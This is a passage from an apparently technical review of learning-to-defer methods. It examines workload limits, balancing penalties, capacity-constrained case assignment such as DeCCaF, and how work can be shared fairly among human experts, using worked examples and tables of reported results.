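| TDEF with original and rescaled costs | Negative rewards |
| Rescaled TDEF and MILD with all margins at 1 | Reward formula |
| MILD with all margins at 1 and with a tuned common margin | Scale of the scores |
| MILD with a tuned common margin and with separate margins | Treating experts differently |
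| Separate margins and a score shift chosen after training | Using margins during training |
| Separate margins with and without the consistency repair | Shift in the ideal threshold |

Each version should get the same number of tuning trials, including for the strength of the penalty on large parameters. The main result would be the deferral loss on new questions. The replication should also measure how often the router sends the specialist the inputs it should handle and how often it sends the specialist inputs that belong elsewhere.

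One series of experiments should vary the amount of training data while keeping coverage at 90/10. If the margins mainly compensate for having few specialist examples, their advantage over a well-tuned consistent loss should disappear as the data grow. A separate series should hold the number of specialist examples constant and vary the number won by the generalist, to test whether the imbalance itself does harm.

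## Workload limits and balancing penalties

Another group of remedies sets limits on the share of cases deferred to each expert, for three reasons. The first is to lower the deferral loss when a router neglects a useful specialist. The second is capacity, since a doctor who can read 50 scans a day can't take 80, however accurate she is. The third is fairness among the people who do the work, for instance when colleagues on the same salary should carry similar loads. A limit that raises the loss fails the first aim, but a hospital that needs a workable or fair rota may accept a somewhat higher loss.

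### What a minimum share costs

In the earlier example, two experts charge the same price and are right on 90 and 85 percent of every kind of input, so the best router never uses the weaker one. Requiring the router to send the weaker expert at least 20 percent of the inputs raises the lowest attainable loss from 0.10 to $0.8\times0.10+0.2\times0.15=0.11$. In general, if an expert's expected cost is at least $\delta$ above that of the best alternative on every input, giving that expert a minimum share of $m$ raises the lowest attainable loss by at least $m\delta$, however well the router is trained.

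A minimum share can still help a router that is worse than the best attainable one. The next table uses the flag that marks 80 percent of the specialist's inputs. In both columns, the router starts by sending every input to the generalist. To meet the minimum share, it then reassigns inputs to the specialist in order of the specialist's relative score, so the flagged inputs go first.

| Minimum share for the specialist | Loss, 10% false alarms | Loss, 5% false alarms |
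|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| 12.5% | 0.107 | 0.065 |
| 20% | 0.139 | 0.137 |

The collapse was correct with the weaker flag, so any minimum share increases the loss. With the better flag, the router had missed predictable exceptions, and a minimum share of 12.5 percent reduces its loss to the lowest attainable level. A higher minimum also diverts unflagged inputs from the generalist, which nearly always gets them right, so raising the minimum to about 16 percent cancels the whole gain.

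A limit can therefore correct an under-trained router if the exceptions are predictable, the router already ranks the inputs in roughly the right order, and the limit is close to the share the best attainable router would use. If the router chose the 12.5 percent at random rather than by rank, the loss would rise to 0.20.

### Penalties on the average share

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeferredSeg*, use a balancing penalty in medical image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels of a scan belong to an organ or tumour. For each pixel, their router either keeps the model's answer or takes that of one of several experts. Let $\bar s_k$ be expert $k$'s softmax value averaged over all the pixels in a training batch. The penalty is

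$$\sum_{k}\Big[\max(\bar s_k-u_k,\,0)+\max(l_k-\bar s_k,\,0)\Big],$$

where $l_k$ and $u_k$ are the lower and upper bounds for that expert. The penalty is zero inside the bounds and grows in proportion to the distance outside them. With three experts, Tian and colleagues set every lower bound at 5 percent and the upper bounds at 35, 25 and 30 percent. When an expert falls below its lower bound, the penalty works like a subsidy that rewards the router for moving probability to that expert on any pixel, whether or not the expert is good at it.

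They tested the penalty on prostate scans from the PROMISE12 collection, running each version with three random seeds. The Dice score measures how well the predicted area overlaps the true one, and sensitivity is the share of the organ's pixels that the system finds.

| Experts | Training loss | Dice score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Deferral loss alone | 95.39 ± 1.64 | 97.13 ± 2.23 |
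| 3 | With a term for smooth regions | 95.79 ± 1.71 | 97.18 ± 2.31 |
| 3 | With the balancing penalty | 96.59 ± 1.46 | 97.16 ± 2.19 |
| 3 | With both | 96.58 ± 1.04 | 98.34 ± 0.47 |
| 1 | With a term for smooth regions | 97.17 ± 0.63 | 97.29 ± 1.24 |

The penalty alone raised the Dice score by 1.2 points, less than the reported spread. A system with one expert and no balancing penalty still scored higher than any version with three experts, so the penalty recovered only part of the score lost by adding two experts.

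Most shares in the finished systems were far outside the bounds. On PROMISE12, the three experts received 0.8, 8.3 and 1.2 percent of the pixels. In the other 20 tasks that Tian and colleagues report, no expert reached 5 percent. One likely reason is that the penalty applies to average softmax values, while the router sends each pixel to the option with the highest score. If the router gives the model 85 percent and each expert 5 percent on every pixel, it meets every lower bound exactly, but no expert receives any pixels.

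It is also doubtful that balance among the experts produced the gain. In the main tests with simulated experts, one expert was right on 75 percent of organ pixels, 95 percent of background pixels and 90 percent of boundary pixels, and another on 92, 98 and 98 percent. If mistakes within each region were random, a strict minimum share for the weaker expert could only have made the result worse. But the penalty sets lower bounds for the experts and none for the model, so it also pushes pixels from the model towards the experts as a group. This could improve the result wherever the model is the weakest option. Testing a penalty with a lower bound only on the experts' combined share would separate the two explanations.

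These penalties can also be hard to tune. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) tried to make a classifier keep 20 percent of CIFAR-100 images by penalising the squared distance from that target. The classifier kept nothing with a penalty weight of 1 and everything with a weight of 50, and narrowing the range step by step did not produce a weight that worked. They report similar trouble when setting a separate penalty for using each expert, which often took many attempts and sometimes never reached the intended split.

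### Load balancing in mixture-of-experts networks

Balancing penalties are standard in mixture-of-experts networks. Such a network is a single large model in which a router sends each token, a small unit of text, to a few of its many sub-networks. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives the classic balancing loss. With $p$ sub-networks, it is

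$$a\,p\sum_{k=1}^{p} d_k\,\bar s_k ,$$

where $d_k$ is the share of tokens that sub-network $k$ actually receives, $\bar s_k$ is its average softmax value, and $a$ sets the strength of the loss. Suppose there are eight sub-networks and each token goes to one of them. The loss is then $a$ if the work is evenly split and $8a$ if one sub-network gets every token with certainty. Since $d_k$ is a count, it has no gradient, so training pushes down the softmax values of the busiest sub-networks hardest.

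Li names two purposes for this loss. The first is to prevent collapse during training. A sub-network that the router does not select gets no gradient from that token, so it does not improve, and the router becomes even less likely to select it. A chance early lead can therefore become permanent. The second is speed, because the sub-networks run on different processors and one overloaded processor delays the rest.

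Neither purpose carries over well to fixed experts. A fixed expert that receives no inputs loses no skill, because its answers do not depend on the router's training. The router also keeps learning about that expert. In ordinary two-stage training, each example comes with the costs of all the experts, so the loss adjusts every expert's score whichever one the router would pick. A jointly trained classifier does keep learning, however, and *When More Experts Hurt* reports that it can underfit its training data when there are several experts.

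A further exception applies when the system learns from its own decisions while in use. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system of this type, which receives human feedback only on the cases it defers, and only after a delay. If several experts are available and the router never consults one of them, it cannot correct an underestimate of that expert's performance. Sending that expert a small random sample of inputs would provide the missing feedback, but this is not a reason to aim for equal shares.

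The speed argument is weaker for fixed models because their owner can usually run more copies, which is impossible with a doctor. Li describes how DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, duplicates its busiest sub-networks. A firm that rents its generalist model can likewise buy more calls instead of sending questions to a worse model.

Li points out that even within mixture-of-experts networks, useful specialisation may be uneven, and that a strong balancing loss interferes with learning. DeepSeek-V3 therefore relies mainly on a different method. After each batch, it adds a small amount to the scores of under-used sub-networks and subtracts the same amount from those of over-used ones. This adjustment changes which sub-networks the router selects but contributes no gradient of its own.

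### Assigning cases under hard limits

When capacity is the reason for the limit, the system can enforce it when it makes the decisions. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, do this for fraud review with a method called DeCCaF. It first estimates how likely each analyst is to be wrong on each case. It then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, for example a day's work. Let $\hat e_{ik}$ be the estimated error probability of reviewer $k$ on case $i$, and let $A_{ik}$ be 1 if that reviewer gets the case and 0 otherwise. If reviewer $k$ can take $H_k$ cases, the problem is

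$$\min_{A}\ \sum_i\sum_k \hat e_{ik}A_{ik}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k A_{ik}=1\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_i A_{ik}\le H_k\ \text{ for every } k .$$

(The published formula minimises the probability of being correct, but this is a misprint, since the text says to maximise it.) The capacities are used only at this stage, so the system can adapt to holidays and sick leave without retraining.

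To see why it helps to look at the whole batch, suppose a senior analyst has time for one of three cases and a junior analyst can take the other two.

| Case | Senior's chance of error | Junior's chance of error | Senior's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| B | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| C | 15% | 30% | 15 points |

The senior is better on every case, so without limits she would take all three, with 0.30 expected errors. A system that handles the cases in order uses up her capacity on case A, which leads to 0.85 expected errors. Giving her the case she is most likely to get right has the same result. The best assignment gives her case B, where her advantage is largest, and leads to 0.50 expected errors. Of the increase from 0.30 to 0.85, the capacity limit therefore accounts for 0.20 and poor matching for 0.35.

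Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of synthetic bank account applications. An alert model flags suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and a classifier review them. Each training alert had only one analyst's decision, as is common in practice, so DeCCaF fits a single model to all the analysts, with the analyst's identity as an input. The main baseline was a one-vs-all method with a separate model for each analyst, which assigns each alert to the highest-scoring analyst who still has capacity. The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts when a missed fraud costs 1. The first column is the share of legitimate applications that the alert model flags.

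| Flagged | Cost of a false alarm | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in all six settings, between 6 and 15 percent below one-vs-all. Each analyst and the classifier had to take about a tenth of the alerts, so random assignment and both deferral methods divided the alerts in the same shares. The gains over random assignment therefore come entirely from matching cases to reviewers better. Alves and colleagues credit the gain over one-vs-all to modelling the analysts jointly, but DeCCaF also assigns the whole batch at once, and the experiment does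 not separate the two effects.

Matching cases to experts can only work as well as the estimates of the experts' errors. In the first row's setting, the estimates were no better than chance at separating the analysts' right decisions from their wrong ones, and DeCCaF beat random assignment in 14 of 25 test variations.

The published objective also leaves out how much is at stake in each alert. Alves and colleagues account for costs by weighting the training examples, so $\hat e_{ik}$ is a cost-weighted error probability. The expected cost of an assignment is this probability multiplied by the alert's average weight. That weight is the same for all reviewers of one alert, so it does not affect assignments when capacity is unlimited, but it does matter when alerts must share an analyst's limited time. With a false-alarm cost of 0.057, an alert with a 50 percent chance of fraud has an average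 weight of 0.53, compared with 0.15 for an alert with a 10 percent chance. The same reduction in $\hat e_{ik}$ therefore lowers expected cost about 3.5 times as much on the more suspicious alert, and adding the weight to the objective might lower DeCCaF's costs further.

### A capacity limit as a price

In the three-case example, the firm could reach the best assignment without looking at the batch as a whole. If it charged between 0.15 and 0.40 for each use of the senior analyst, only case B would justify the charge. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, prove a general result of this kind for a classifier and one human expert. If the expert may take at most a certain share of the inputs, the lowest-loss rule defers when

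$$P(\text{expert right}\mid x)-\kappa\;>\;\max_y P(y\mid x),$$

where $\kappa$ is the same for every input. The limit thus has the same effect as a higher price for the expert. A minimum share works the other way, as a subsidy. Their theorem covers any number of options and constraints, so with several experts each limit adds its own fixed amount.

The method needs no retraining, because it estimates the probabilities once and then searches for the smallest $\kappa$ that keeps the expert's share within the limit on validation data. The search is simple because the share never increases as $\kappa$ rises. The value of $\kappa$ depends on the available capacity, unlike the inverse-coverage weights used against class imbalance. If the expert's share is already within the limit, $\kappa$ is zero and the router does not change.

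When inputs tie, a deferral rule may have to choose among them at random. Suppose the expert has the same advantage on every input and may take 30 percent of them. Any fixed threshold then defers everything or nothing, so the system has to defer 30 percent at random. Charusaie and Samadi show that without randomness, finding the best rule can be as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit in a bag of limited size. They also bound how far the share of new inputs deferred can exceed the limit, and the bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of validation examples. Their experiments test fairness between demographic groups rather than workload limits, so the support for this use is theoretical.

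A fixed penalty controls only the average workload. If a router defers an average of 10 percent of 500 daily cases, a reviewer who can handle 50 would receive too many on nearly half of all days. To stay within 50 on about 95 percent of days, the router could defer only about 8 percent. When the daily limit is strict, it is safer to assign cases in batches, as DeCCaF does. When cases arrive one at a time and need an immediate decision, a penalty is easier to apply.

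Nguyen and colleagues build the limits into training instead. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which expert should handle each training example and fitting the router to those estimates. Between the two steps, it adjusts the estimates just enough to bring each expert's average share within set bounds. It does this by multiplying each expert's probability by a fixed factor, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. This avoids tuning a penalty weight by trial and error, but the bounds apply to average probabilities on the training data, so they do not strictly guarantee each expert's share once the system is in use. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues also constrain training in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024), but they target the share of inputs that the AI handles alone.

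### Sharing work among people

Nguyen and colleagues argue that relying heavily on the best expert can be unfair. When pay depends on the amount of work, as in crowdsourcing, the best workers may welcome the extra tasks. But more accurate radiologists on fixed salaries would get more work for the same pay. Assigning each expert a price does not easily solve this, because colleagues on similar salaries have similar prices.

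Overwork can also cause errors. Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50. If an expert's error rate rises with workload, spreading the work can also lower the loss. Suppose a senior doctor is wrong on 5 percent of her first 50 cases in a day and on 20 percent after that, while a junior colleague is wrong on 10 percent of the first 50. If the senior takes all 100 cases, the expected number of errors is 12.5. If they take 50 each, it is 7.5. A router trained only on the senior's answers from quiet days would not account for her higher error rate after 50 cases.

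*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) gives the router the person's accumulated workload along with the input, then maximises accuracy within lower and upper limits on that workload. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* points out a similar effect from queues. When review capacity is limited, the cost of deferring a case depends on the current state of the system as well as on the case.

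*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) describes an earlier method meant to spread the load without setting any limit. The system gives each expert a weight for each input and combines their answers. To keep the system from relying on one person, the method ignores each expert's answer at random during training and leaves that expert's weight unchanged on that example. The paper reports a test on about 25,000 Twitter posts, some of them offensive, with 20 simulated experts and a 20 percent chance of ignoring each answer.

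The system was right on 92 percent of posts, and the classifier alone on 89 percent. A rival method that sent every post to the few most accurate experts reached 96 percent. A variant of the system that also minimised the error rate for the worse-served dialect group reached 98 percent, so a system can share work and still be highly accurate. That variant addresses fairness to the people who wrote the posts, not to the reviewers. The evidence that the work was more evenly spread is a plot of the experts' weights from a single run.

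Randomly ignoring experts would help less with a router that picks only one. If training ignores every expert equally often, all the average rewards shrink by the same factor, so the same expert still has the highest reward and a well-trained router would make the same choices as before. One version of Keswani and colleagues' system consults only a few experts, drawn at random in proportion to their weights, so more even weights do lead to more even workloads. They acknowledge that the method does not limit the load on a small group of experts.

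Giving every analyst the same number of cases can still be unfair. Alves and colleagues warn that a deferral system might send the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, whose measured accuracy would then fall below that of colleagues with easier cases. Managers who judge analysts by their error rates could then rank the best analyst last. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging performance on those. These cases would also provide fresh training data, which is useful because people's accuracy can change.
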